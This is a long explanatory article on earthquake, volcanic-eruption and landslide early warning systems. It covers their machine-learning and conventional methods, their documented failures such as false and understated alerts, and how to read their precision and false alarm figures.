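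One evaluation of ShakeAlert covered 55 California earthquakes above magnitude 4.5 from January 2021 to February 2024, using the highest magnitude the system estimated for each. Three were magnitude 5.4 or more, and ShakeAlert identified all three as such. It also put seven smaller earthquakes in that class, so three of its ten "large" classifications were right.

| | Learned classifier | ShakeAlert |
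|---|---|---|
| Input | One strainmeter station | At least four seismic stations |
| Conditions | Offline, with P waves marked by hand | Real time |
| Data | 1,949 recordings of earthquakes from magnitude 3.5 up | 55 earthquakes above magnitude 4.5 |
| Of which 5.4 or more | 102 recordings | 3 earthquakes |
| Precision (share of "large" answers that were right) | 79% | 30% |
| Hit rate | 81% | 100% |

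Precision is one minus the false alarm ratio, and it differs from accuracy, the word in Phelan's headline. ShakeAlert classified 48 of the 55 earthquakes correctly, an accuracy of 87%, but that figure means little because only three of them were large. The 30% precision is also uncertain because it is based on only ten cases, and the long-run figure could plausibly be between about 10% and 60%.

The comparison between the two columns favours the classifier, because its data include many earthquakes between magnitude 3.5 and 4.5, which are easy to tell from a 5.4. ShakeAlert's list starts above that range. Sawi and colleagues write that their results aren't meant as a direct analogue of the real-time system. All ten earthquakes were real, so ShakeAlert's 30% measures how often the system overestimates a moderate earthquake. It doesn't cover alerts for earthquakes that never happened, or whether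 the alert came in time.

Sawi and colleagues ran a much smaller test on the fibre itself, a 15 km telecommunications cable between Arcata and Eureka in northern California. They kept one large earthquake, the magnitude 7.0 off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, out of the training. Using the cable's data, the models trained on strainmeters correctly classified it as large 96% of the time. That is encouraging because the models had not been trained on fibre data, but one large earthquake isn't enough to calculate a false alarm ratio.

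The result is consistent with the earlier borehole evidence in *Improving Earthquake Rapid Response and Early Warning Performance* that large and small earthquakes start alike, because most earthquakes below magnitude 5.4 end within four seconds. The classifier only has to detect that a rupture is still going.

Sawi and colleagues propose using the classifier to detect offshore earthquakes, which would trigger alerts in a fixed area near where a cable comes ashore. On the seabed, swell and currents make noise in the same low-frequency band that the classifier relies on, and nobody has yet shown how well it works in that noise.

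### Five failures and their causes

By Google's own count, Android Earthquake Alerts issued three false alerts among 1,279 events up to March 2024, a false alarm ratio of 0.2%. That is far below Japan's ratio, but it counts only alerts sent when there was no earthquake. It leaves out alerts that got the size of a real earthquake wrong, as happened in the system's worst known failure.

| Date | Place of the alert | Operator | Magnitude in the alert | What had happened | Learned model in the published cause? |
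|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Türkiye | Google | 4.5 to 4.9 | Magnitude 7.8 | None described |
| 4 December 2025 | Nevada | USGS | 5.9 | No earthquake | No |
| 8 June 2026 | Northern Japan | Japan Meteorological Agency | 5.4 | Magnitude 8.2 near the Philippines | No |
| 24 August 2026 | Sichuan | Institute of Care-Life | 7.7 | Magnitude 4.7 | No cause given at the time |
| 16 October 2026 | Northern and central Japan | Japan Meteorological Agency | 9.9 | Magnitude 6.9 near Kamchatka | No |

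When two large earthquakes struck Türkiye on the same day, Google's system detected the first, which began at 04:17, when most people were asleep. But it estimated the magnitude at 4.9 instead of 7.8, which understates the energy by a factor of more than 20,000. Android sounds its loud "Take Action" alarm, which overrides a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, only where it expects strong shaking, and a magnitude 4.9 earthquake shakes only a small area strongly. The system sent that alarm to 469 phones. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received it, some with up to 35 seconds' warning. Half a million received the quieter notice meant for light shaking. For the second earthquake, the loud alarm went to 8,158 phones.

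Google's researchers blamed "limitations to the detection algorithms". When they changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake, the simulated system sent ten million loud alarms and 67 million quiet ones. Because they tested the new version on the earthquake that prompted the change, the result shows that it can handle that earthquake, but not how it would perform in another one of magnitude 7.8.

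On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert falsely reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, and phones received the alert through the federal emergency channel, the MyShake app and their own operating systems. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the system had received bad readings from five seismometers near the California border. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the data from three of them, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise.

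EPIC's four-station rule protects well against stray readings when stations fail independently. If each station had a one in a thousand chance of a bad reading at a given moment, the chance of four particular stations all having one at that moment would be one in a trillion. But three of the Nevada stations shared a technical fault, so only one more station had to give a bad reading at the same time to meet the rule.

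The location probably made matters worse. *Integrating fiber-optic seismic arrays into earthquake early warning systems* explains that most warning algorithms need stations close to the earthquake and on several sides of it. They perform poorly at the edge of a network, and Carson City is just outside the three states that ShakeAlert serves. USGS acknowledged that its safeguards had been insufficient and said it would change how the software recognises false triggers.

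At 08:45 on 8 June 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a lower-grade alert for a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Miyagi and forecast shaking of up to intensity 4 across the Tohoku region. No earthquake in Japan reached even intensity 1 at that time. The instruments had picked up waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines that had begun about seven minutes earlier. Waves from that far away come up steeply through the Earth and reach neighbouring stations at almost the same time, much as waves from a small earthquake directly underneath would. By the last update, the software had moved the estimated source to Akita and raised the magnitude to 5.7. The agency said it would look for better ways to recognise distant earthquakes.

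Four months later the system got a distant earthquake wrong again, and this time the public received the warning. At about 12:38 on 16 October a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Kamchatka at a depth of 160 km. Two minutes later the agency warned everyone from Hokkaido to central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, with shaking of up to 7, the top of the intensity scale. The strongest shaking Japan recorded from the earthquake was 1. The alarm sounded on millions of phones, and a railway's protection system cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line out of Tokyo. *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (Metropolis, 2026) points out that the largest earthquake ever recorded by instruments, in Chile in 1960, was a 9.5. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had withdrawn a public one.

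The agency's first statement gave only the wrong location and magnitude. That evening, it said that the software had applied a magnitude formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan to one far outside that area, according to TECH+'s *気象庁、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026). Such a formula estimates magnitude from the motion at a station and corrects for distance, since a weak signal from far away may mean a large earthquake. Its developers fit the correction to a limited range of distances, and it can be badly wrong outside that range.

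The software had also used one source location to calculate the magnitude and a different one to predict the shaking. If the second location is nearer to Japan than the first, the software calculates a huge magnitude because the source seems far away, then predicts shaking as if the earthquake were close to Japan.

On 17 November the agency announced that it had repaired two faults. According to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*, a programming defect had allowed the two calculations to use different locations, and a human error during a system update had let distant sources into the magnitude calculation, although the design excluded them. Akinai (2026), in *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪*, reports that the agency had added a safeguard against this type of error in 2020, but it wasn't working. In July of that year, the software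 had placed a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near the remote island of Torishima much closer to Tokyo, off the Boso Peninsula, and issued an excessive warning. The update had disabled the safeguard without anyone noticing.

The Institute of Care-Life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, runs its own warning network. Five seconds after an earthquake near Yibin, Sichuan, it issued an alert for magnitude 7.7. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) lists the revisions: 6.4 at the sixth second, 3.7 at the seventh, 4.1 at the eighth and 3.9 at the sixteenth. The national earthquake centre put the magnitude at 4.7, so the final estimate was 0.8 too low. Many systems' first estimates are too low by only slightly more.

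The magnitude estimate fell by four units in two seconds, which suggests that the first estimate rested on very little data, perhaps a single bad reading. The institute apologised that day without announcing a cause. Waiting two more seconds would have avoided the alarm, but it would also have added about 7 km to the radius of the blind zone, which matters to people close to a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake.

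Sichuan is the only one of the five cases in which the published explanation doesn't rule out a machine-learning model, because there was hardly any explanation. Some Chinese systems, such as the Fujian agency's, use machine learning to estimate magnitude, but that isn't evidence about the laboratory in Chengdu. The operators in Nevada and in both Japanese cases gave specific causes involving sensors, communications, waves from distant earthquakes and programming. Google has not described any machine learning in its detection system.

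A public database of AI incidents still lists the Nevada alert, although ShakeAlert's operational algorithms are conventional. The entry makes sense only if "AI" covers any automatic decision. Anyone who used such entries to estimate how often AI fails in hazard warning would be counting broken data links. Learned models are missing from this list mostly because few of them issue public alerts, so their absence is very weak evidence of how reliable they would be.

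### When the alerts worked

The Android system did much better in April 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, off Türkiye's north-west coast. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million people. Although the source was offshore, there were so many phones along the coast that they detected the earthquake before traditional stations did. The median warning was 56 seconds and the longest was 150 seconds, measured to the arrival of weak shaking. People near the source had less warning.

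Google's researchers put precision at 99% and true positives at 90% for a single earthquake, in Marmara, of a size that warning systems generally handle well. The magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in 2023 released about 250 times as much energy, so the Marmara results don't show whether the changed algorithm would handle an earthquake that large correctly. The magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 would be a closer test. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed there and had received no reply when it published.

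The alerts for the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026 also appear to have worked. Boone and Rodriguez reported that large numbers of people received phone warnings. Judging these alerts as Stogaitis and colleagues judged the Marmara alerts would also require the estimated magnitudes and the number of seconds people had before the shaking.

ShakeAlert's most demanding recent test was the Cape Mendocino earthquake of December 2024. The system's first magnitude estimate was far too low, but it sent about five million alerts to phones in California and Oregon. The longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place. This result was partly luck. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* found that one station had triggered early on a spurious signal, and that this error happened to keep the estimated location, and therefore the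 magnitude, closer to the truth. The paper lists the handling of spurious triggers among the problems the earthquake exposed. Almost exactly a year later, five bad readings produced the Nevada alert.

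## Can a model warn of a volcanic eruption?

Unlike an earthquake alert, a volcano alarm has to go out before the event starts, based on signs that may not lead to an eruption. The best-documented learned model, built for Whakaari (also called White Island) in New Zealand, forecast six of seven past eruptions in tests, but its seismic station failed before another eruption occurred. A conventional method at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of Réunion, has a stronger record, with timely alarms for 22 of 24 eruptions in ten years.

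### What instruments record before an eruption

Observatories rely most on seismometers, which record earthquakes and tremor, a continuous vibration that can last for hours or weeks. Volcano-tectonic earthquakes are sharp shocks from breaking rock. Volcanologists usually attribute the slower long-period earthquakes to fluid moving through cracks. Tiltmeters and satellite-positioning stations show whether the ground is swelling. Gas instruments measure sulphur dioxide, which comes from magma, and hydrogen sulphide, which tends to dominate when the gas has passed through hot groundwater.

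At Poás, in Costa Rica, these signs were strong in 2017. The ratio of sulphur dioxide to carbon dioxide rose from under 0.07 in late March to more than 5 after 9 April, and the most violent explosion came on 14 April. The authorities closed the national park on 9 April because of the gas, but nobody forecast the explosion's timing or size. In *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*, Stix, de Moor and Aiuppa (2025) reviewed sudden eruptions at six volcanoes, including Poás, and found that scientists had failed to forecast five of them.

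Steam-driven (phreatic) eruptions give especially little warning. Magma heats groundwater and feeds gas into it. Minerals from the hot water clog the rock and form a seal, and pressure builds underneath until the seal breaks and steam and gas blow out. Little magma has to move, so the ground may barely swell. Before Ontake erupted in 2014, seismometers recorded about 3,000 small volcano-tectonic earthquakes in three weeks, but the positioning data showed no apparent swelling. Researchers found a slight swelling only when they reprocessed those data after the eruption.

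Steady gas emissions do not mean a volcano is safe either. Scimex's *How hidden pressure builds in Whakaari volcano's underground pathways* describes an analysis of 14 years of gas measurements. The measurements suggest that minerals clog some paths through the rock while others still carry gas to the surface, which hides the growing pressure.

Some sudden eruptions have a long build-up, but it doesn't show when the eruption will come. At Stromboli, an Italian island volcano, carbon dioxide began rising almost a year before the July 2019 explosion that killed a hiker. The summit swelled rapidly only in the last 12 minutes.

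### Alert levels and forecasts

A volcano alert level is a number that experts set to describe a volcano's present state. New Zealand's scale runs from 0 (no unrest) to 5 (major eruption). Monitoring scientists review the level at least once a week and usually decide it by vote. GeoNet, the country's hazard-monitoring programme, describes the level as "not a forecast of future activity" in its bulletin *Whakaari Volcano*. Definitions differ elsewhere, and Alaska's levels include some forecasting.

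On 18 November 2019 GNS Science, the agency then responsible for monitoring New Zealand's volcanoes, raised Whakaari's alert level to 2 because sulphur dioxide and tremor had increased. In *Whakaari/White Island*, the duty volcanologist, Rosenberg (2019), wrote that the volcano "may be entering a period where eruptive activity is more likely than normal". Level 2 is the highest level for a volcano that isn't erupting, so GNS Science could not raise it further if the danger grew before an eruption. Whakaari erupted three weeks later, on 9 December, with 47 people on the island. The eruption killed 22 of them, and prosecutions followed.

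The agency also produced a forecast, using a method called expert elicitation, in which each scientist independently gives a probability. On 2 December the panel's estimates put the chance of an eruption in the next four weeks at 8% to 14%. A four-week forecast contains 14 periods of 48 hours, so if the risk is constant, the chance in any one of them is

*p*₄₈ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/14)

which gives 0.6% to 1.1%. The base rate at Whakaari was 0.37%, from six eruptions in 1,617 such periods. The experts therefore put the danger at roughly two to three times its ordinary value.

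Alert levels and elicitation both depend on meetings. The University of Auckland's *Eruption alert system would have given 16 hours' warning at Whakaari* (2020) reports that New Zealand had no advanced real-time warning system for eruptions and scientists generally updated the alert level every few weeks or months. They would have needed to notice a change overnight, call a meeting and agree on what it meant.

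### From tremor to an alarm at Whakaari

*Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that updates its forecast every ten minutes. Its only input is tremor from one seismic station about a kilometre from the vents. Software averages the ground's speed over ten minutes in three frequency bands, and calculates a fourth series from the ratio between the two higher bands. It then cuts nine years of these data into overlapping 48-hour windows. A window is labelled 1 if an eruption followed within 48 hours, and 0 if not.

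For each window the software calculates 706 features, such as the average, the highest value, the slope, and the strength of oscillations that repeat every 40 minutes or every four hours. Engineers developed this technique to find signs that steel-casting equipment was about to break down. A statistical test then picks out the features whose values differ between the two kinds of window. At a 5% significance level, about 35 of the 706 would pass by chance, so the procedure applies a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests.

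Decision trees then use the remaining features to sort windows through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the four-hour oscillation is stronger than a certain value. Quiet windows vastly outnumber the others, so the training procedure discards quiet windows at random until the two kinds are balanced. Repeating this 100 times with different discards produces 100 trees. The model's score is the share of trees that vote for an eruption. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of eruption, because eruptions were far more common in the balanced training data than they are at the volcano.

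An alarm starts when the score passes the threshold and ends when it has stayed below for 48 hours.

One of the most useful features was a burst of tremor lasting about four hours, with a 40-minute oscillation on top. These bursts came hours to days before most of the eruptions. Dempsey and colleagues suggest that they mark hot gas and fluid from magma entering the groundwater, though the model does not depend on that explanation. In 2019 the burst came about 16 hours before the eruption at 14:11, so an alarm would have sounded at around ten the previous evening, before the day's tours set out.

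To test the model, the developers left out one eruptive period at a time, trained it on the rest, and checked whether the alarm sounded before the period they had left out. They later improved the model by filtering out distant earthquakes, rescaling the four data series so that none dominated, and retraining it after the first eruption in a sequence. The table shows both versions.

| Version | Threshold | Eruptions caught | Time under alarm | Chance of an eruption |
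|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.80 | 5 of 7 | 31 days a year | 8.6% per alarm |
| 2020 | 0.93 | 4 of 7 | 9 days a year | 15% per alarm |
| Improved | 0.88 | 6 of 7 | 14 days a year | 8.1% per 48 hours |

Up to November 2019, the improved model would have been under alarm for 124 days, or 62 periods of 48 hours. Five eruptions fell within those periods, which gives the 8.1%. Outside the alarms there was one eruption in about 1,555 periods, a chance of 0.064%. The risk was therefore about 126 times as high during an alarm, but an eruption in the next two days was still unlikely. Whether 8% is enough to close an island depends on what closure costs and who bears the risk.

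The improved model caught six of seven eruptions, but the sample is small and less varied than that count suggests, because three of the seven happened within eight days in October 2013. The model caught the second of those three with confidence only after it was retrained on the first. Counted by eruptive period, it caught four of five. The 2020 model did worse when Dempsey and colleagues trained it only on eruptions that had already happened at each point, as a working observatory would have had to do. It anticipated the eruptions of October 2013 and December 2019 but missed the one in August 2013.

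The developers also showed how easily such a record can mislead. They picked two features by hand and tuned an alarm on all seven eruptions at once. It caught six of them with only 12 alarms, so half its alarms were right, but they expected it to do very poorly on future eruptions because they had tested it on the same eruptions they used to tune it.

### The eruption the model missed

The model missed the eruption of April 2016, when Whakaari was at Level 1. Tremor was low, and the ejected material contained no fresh magma, so this was probably a pure steam explosion without the hot fluid that preceded the others. The model was trained on those other eruptions, so its training data contained no similar example.

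The tremor may have contained a warning sign, though. Stix, Miller and Liu (2024), in *Accurate hindcasting of explosive eruptions at Whakaari, New Zealand*, examined banded tremor, in which peaks and quiet spells alternate. Before the 2019 eruption, the gaps between peaks shrank from more than 26 hours to less than five. A straight line fitted to the gaps reached zero 10.2 hours before the eruption. For 2016 the same method was off by 2.6 hours, although the full set of peaks was available only eight hours before the explosion.

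A person could apply this rule with a ruler, and in 2019 its forecast would have settled on about the right date a week before the eruption. But the researchers found the rule after both eruptions. They saw no clear bands before the eruptions of 2012 and August 2013, and in October 2013 the bands were too poorly defined to use. They wrote that nobody had yet successfully forecast a phreatic eruption.

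When the developers converted the model's score into a probability, it was 2% to 4% per 48 hours in the days before the 2019 eruption, compared with the expert panel's 0.6% to 1.1%. Both estimates were low but above the base rate.

After the eruption, the panel's and the model's forecasts diverged. Tremor rose to very high levels, and scientists saw steam and mud jetting from the vents. Between 11 and 14 December the panel put the chance of another explosion at 40% to 60% a day, but none came. The model's estimate never went above about 4% per 48 hours. It was still responding to the burst from before the eruption and fell once that burst had left the 48-hour window, so the low estimate didn't come from interpreting the new tremor correctly. The panel may also have estimated high out of caution, since recovery teams were risking their lives on the island.

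### Eighteen months without an eruption

In February 2020 the developers began running the model on live data, and it automatically emailed a private account whenever the score passed the threshold. They reviewed its performance up to August 2021. Whakaari didn't erupt in that time, and the model raised three false alarms.

Distant earthquakes caused all three false alarms. The first came in August 2020 during a swarm 85 km to the north, and the second in September after another earthquake in the same swarm. The third followed three very large earthquakes in March 2021, up to magnitude 8.1, two of them about 900 km away. The shaking raised the ten-minute averages, and the model treated the rise as tremor. A volcanologist could tell the difference from the waveforms, and there was time to check because the score climbed over several hours.

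The developers' filter leaves out 150 seconds around any sudden spike in each ten-minute stretch. For longer shaking, it also takes the lower of two successive averages. In a replay it removed all three false alarms, as expected of a filter designed around the earthquakes behind them. It could also remove earthquakes from inside the volcano that are worth knowing about.

Because no eruption occurred during the trial, it prospectively tested only for false alarms and could not measure the hit rate. Graham Leonard of GNS Science cautioned in Eos (2020) against seeing the tool as a "silver bullet".

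The model had no data when Whakaari began a new eruptive episode in May 2024, with several weak eruptions. Staff couldn't visit the island to service the instruments, and the last working station had stopped in August 2022, according to GNS Science's *Whakaari monitoring update* (2024). When the volcano seemed to erupt for a few minutes in October 2025, scientists raised the alert level to 3 based on observations from cameras, satellites and flights, according to 1News' *White Island alert raised after 'possible eruption' unfolds* (2025).

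According to 1XX's *Whakaari Keeps Rumbling as Two-Year Eruption Cycle Continues*, Earth Sciences New Zealand, which now includes GNS Science, can't tell alert Level 1 from Level 2 without instruments on the island. It has therefore set a minimum level of 2, so visitors can't tell whether Level 2 means that the volcano is restless or only that it has no instruments on it. In September 2026 the level was still 2, although gas emissions had been declining since December 2024 and nobody had seen an eruption since March.

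The agency has since built a model for this situation. *Probabilistic, Multi‐Sensor Eruption Forecasting* (Behr, Christophersen and Miller, 2025) describes a Bayesian network, which uses conditional probabilities to link the chance of an eruption to several kinds of measurement. If one measurement is missing, the network can still estimate that chance from the others. It can use tremor, earthquake rates and emissions of three gases, but now runs on gas data alone. Earth Sciences New Zealand's *New tool can forecast eruptions when volcano data goes offline* (2025) reports that in a retrospective test the model gave raised probabilities days to weeks before all three explosive eruptions between 2013 and 2019. Without data from instruments on the island, it would have given useful forecasts for two of them.

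### Learning from other volcanoes

*Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* pooled data from 24 volcanoes, 11 of which had only one eruption on record. An earlier paper, *Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption*, used the tremor pattern before one Whakaari eruption as a template and found that it matched the run-up to others better than it matched quiet periods. The pattern is a weeks-long rise in the ratio between two frequency bands, which may mean that gas is collecting under a seal. It also appeared before eruptions at Ruapehu and Tongariro, two other New Zealand volcanoes.

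The 24-volcano study used the same procedure as the Whakaari model, with one station per volcano and 41 eruptions. Because stations sit at different distances from their vents, the study first rescaled each volcano's data to a common average and spread. It then trained the model on all but one volcano, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each of the others. It did this for all 24 volcanoes together, and separately for nine with magmatic eruptions and six with steam-driven ones.

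The researchers compared the model with tremor amplitude, a simple measure that many observatories already watch. They gave amplitude an advantage by scaling it with hindsight and choosing the best of three ways to smooth it. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen window from before an eruption scores higher than a randomly chosen quiet one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

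| Tested on | Model trained on that volcano | Model trained on other volcanoes | Tremor amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Bezymianny, Russia | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Magmatic group | – | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Steam-driven group | – | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| All 24 volcanoes | – | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Training on data from other volcanoes barely reduced the model's performance at Bezymianny and Copahue, and improved it at Whakaari. The pooled model's score rose before the 2016 eruption that the local model had missed. Its advantage over tremor amplitude was largest at magmatic volcanoes, where amplitude did no better than chance, and modest for steam-driven eruptions.

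An AUC of 0.8 is far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores for quiet and pre-eruption windows followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the pre-eruption windows would also flag about 36% of the quiet ones. At a volcano that erupts once in decades, nearly all the alarms would be false. The researchers call it premature to say the model is good enough for operational use.

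The model gave no sign of the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle, in Chile, where the recording began only 20 days beforehand and the station was 10 km from the crater. Its score was ambiguous before the initial fissure phase of Iceland's 2010 Eyjafjallajökull eruption, but it responded better to the explosions that followed. At Copahue, the score stayed high between closely spaced eruptions. Adding volcanoes beyond about a dozen brought little improvement, so more data of the same kind probably won't solve these problems. The score also doesn't indicate how large an eruption would be.

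In PreventionWeb's *Next-generation forecasting tool for volcanic eruptions*, one of the developers suggests forecasting at volcanoes such as New Zealand's Mount Taranaki, which has never erupted while instruments were monitoring it. A model trained on other volcanoes would be most valuable at such sites, but nobody could check it against a local eruption beforehand.

### What observatories run

Machine learning mostly helps observatories sort recordings. Thorossian's *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) describes it as a practical part of detecting earthquakes, timing their waves, removing noise and classifying signals. *Automated Classification of Volcanic Earthquakes Using Transformer Encoders* (2025) is an example of signal classification. A classifier that labels earthquakes "long-period" lets the observatory count them faster, and scientists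 still decide what the count means.

Such labels are not fully reliable. Thorossian notes that the categories overlap and follow local conventions, and that the rock a long-period signal travels through may shape it as much as its source does. A volcano also changes during unrest, so a classifier trained in quiet years can become unreliable just when an observatory needs it.

Some machine learning models classify whole periods of unrest. NZ Herald reported that one, by Steinke, Dempsey and Cronin, detected a change in Whakaari's seismicity a few weeks before an eruption in 2012, apparently as the volcanic system sealed itself. At Etna, in Sicily, researchers have used unsupervised pattern matching, which groups similar signals without labels, to identify precursors. Dempsey and colleagues note that attempts to classify the onset of an eruption there had failed.

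Since 2010, Etna has also had an early warning system for lava fountains that uses infrasound, sound too low for people to hear. The method suits a volcano with an open vent, where gas bursts disturb the air directly as activity builds, but wouldn't help at a sealed one. *Short-term detection of volcanic unrest at Mt. Etna* presents a separate warning system that combines data from several stations.

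Detecting an eruption after it has started is easier. *Using dense seismo-acoustic network to provide timely warning* (Le Pichon, Pilger and colleagues, 2021) describes how local networks recorded both of Stromboli's large explosions in 2019 and infrasound stations detected them as far as 3,700 km away. Such detections can help aircraft avoid ash, but they come too late for people at the summit. The swelling 12 minutes before the July explosion could trigger a simple threshold alarm, which would give hikers time only to take cover.

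An unusual rise in the rate of small earthquakes preceded only 30% of 20 eruptions at eight Alaskan volcanoes. The share was 56% for the larger eruptions and 13% at volcanoes with open vents. No threshold on that rate alone, whether learned by a model or chosen by hand, could have given warning of most of the 20 eruptions.

Piton de la Fournaise is a much easier volcano to forecast. It erupts about twice a year, mostly as flowing lava, and earthquakes and ground movement reliably increase in the days or weeks beforehand. *Reappraisal of gap analysis for effusive crises at Piton de la Fournaise* reports that the volcano's observatory anticipated and responded to 81 eruptions between 1979 and September 2021. The observatory must by law tell the civil protection authorities of any change in activity. But the warning signs changed after the summit collapsed in 2007 and changed again from 2016,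 which made some alerts false or late.

The observatory's newer alarm uses jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Magma forcing its way through rock produces jerk of billionths of a metre per second cubed, which a seismometer can register. The alarm detects this one physical signal and needs no learned model. Sciworthy reports 22 successful alarms in 24 eruptions over ten years. The alarms for the other two eruptions, in June 2019 and February 2020, came late.

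About 14% of the jerk alarms were not followed by an eruption, according to SciTechDaily. In each of those cases, magma had moved underground and then stopped. The developers fairly present this as evidence that the tool reliably detects magma movement, but for someone deciding whether to clear the volcano, those alarms were still false. The false alarm ratio is far below that of the Whakaari model, and much of the difference is due to the volcanoes themselves. Piton de la Fournaise erupts twice a year, so its base rate is several times higher, and its magma gives a clearer signal than a steam explosion does.

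A conventional alarm, like a learned one, can fail when it is used at a different volcano. IPGP, the Paris institute that runs the observatory, planned to start testing the jerk method at Etna with INGV in 2026, using a new network of seismometers.

*Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) describes an ongoing test of a physics-based model at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off the coast of Oregon. The researchers are using the model to forecast the next eruption from live data, because models tested on past eruptions benefit from hindsight. They can adjust the model while they wait, but they must document each change.

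## What has machine learning changed in landslide warning?

Most working landslide warnings still depend on a rainfall threshold, a limit engineers derive from past storms. For two decades, Japan has used a small neural network to set that limit, and Hong Kong added a machine-learning model to its warning system in 2026. Researchers have built many other models, but few are used to issue warnings.

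Agencies warn of landslides either for a region or for a single slope. A regional warning uses measured and forecast rain and means slopes somewhere in the area are likely to fail. A warning for a single slope requires installing instruments that track its movement. The Hong Kong Ombudsman (2026) recorded 181 reported landslides on 8 September 2023, when more than 600 mm of rain fell in a day. The city has about 61,000 registered man-made slopes. Even if all 181 landslides had been on those slopes, 99.7% of the slopes would have held, so a correct citywide warning would still have been a false alarm for almost all of them.

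### Why rainfall thresholds raise so many false alarms

Rain weakens a slope by raising the water pressure between the grains of soil, which reduces the friction holding them together. To set a threshold, analysts plot past storms on a graph, mark the ones that caused landslides and draw a line beneath most of them. The most common version relates a storm's average intensity *I* to its duration *D*:

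*I* = *αD*^(−*β*)

Suppose *α* is 15 and *β* is 0.4, with intensity in millimetres per hour. A one-hour storm then crosses the line at 15 mm per hour, and a 24-hour storm crosses it at 4.2 mm per hour, or about 100 mm in total. The agency issues a warning when measured or forecast rain approaches the line.

An agency that wants to miss few landslides has to set its warning threshold low, so many harmless storms also exceed it. In an invented example, 300 storms exceed the threshold in ten years and 30 of them cause landslides, a false alarm ratio of 90%. If the agency raised the threshold until only 100 storms exceeded it, 20 of which caused landslides, the ratio would fall to 80%, but the agency would miss ten landslide storms it used to catch.

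Rainfall alone isn't enough to tell harmful storms from harmless ones. *A dynamic machine learning–based early warning system for daily landslide hazard prediction* (Nocentini, Rosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that rainfall thresholds leave out soil properties and give little detail about where landslides will happen. Some agencies also use rainfall from previous days or a susceptibility map, which grades places by features such as rock, steepness and land use. In their review *Rainfall-Induced Landslide Early Warning System*, Salam, Ahmed and Sammonds (2026) expect such maps to reduce false alarms because agencies can warn only the most susceptible places. But the maps in use are static, so they don't reflect new hillside cuts or forest clearing. Gaps in the landslide records used to set a threshold can also make it less accurate.

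### Learned models for whole regions

Japan's weather agency and prefectures have issued joint landslide alerts since 2005. Osanai, Shimizu and colleagues (2010) describe how a learned model sets the threshold in *Japanese early-warning for debris flows and slope failures using rainfall indices with Radial Basis Function Network*. For each square of a national grid, the software plots past rain as points on a graph. One axis is the rain in the last hour, and the other is the soil water index, an estimate of how much earlier rain the ground still holds. A radial basis function network, a simple kind of neural network, then fits a smooth surface over the graph:

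*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* exp(−|*x* − *cᵢ*|² ÷ 2*σ*²)

Here *x* is a pair of rain values, the *cᵢ* are fixed points spread across the graph, *σ* sets the width of the bump around each one, and training sets the weights *wᵢ*. The surface is high where harmless rain is common and falls towards zero where it has hardly ever occurred. Officials choose one contour as the danger line and issue an alert when they expect the rain to cross it within the next couple of hours. Taiwan's school earthquake alarm can use the bell-shaped function in this formula to compare P waves.

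The network is trained on rain that caused no landslide, which is plentiful in every grid square, so officials need the few recorded landslides only to choose which contour becomes the warning line. False alarms remain common because the line marks unusual rain, most of which is harmless. Anyone can inspect the line, though, and see why an alert went out.

NASA's LHASA (Landslide Hazard Assessment for Situational Awareness) covers most of the world's land using satellite data. Its first version checked whether the past week's rain had been unusually heavy and, if so, whether the ground was susceptible. Stanley, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2021) describe the second version in *Data-Driven Landslide Nowcasting at the Global Scale*. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees added one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs include rain, soil moisture,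 snow, steepness and distance from faults. The researchers trained it on landslides from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on those from 2019 and 2020. The second version was twice as likely as the first to identify a landslide at the same false positive rate.

That raises the hit rate but leaves the number of false alarms about the same. Landslides are so rare at any given place and time that nearly all of LHASA's high-hazard readings will still be false alarms. NASA presents the results as estimates of current hazard and leaves warnings to local authorities.

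In Liguria, in north-west Italy, Nocentini and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, to produce daily landslide hazard maps. They combined daily and earlier rainfall with fixed features such as rock type. They divided the land into slope units, areas that follow the shape of the hillsides, instead of square pixels. They also had to choose places and days without landslides as training examples, and that choice affects how rare landslides are in the training data. Geologists can use graphs of how each input changes the model's output to check whether its behaviour makes physical sense.

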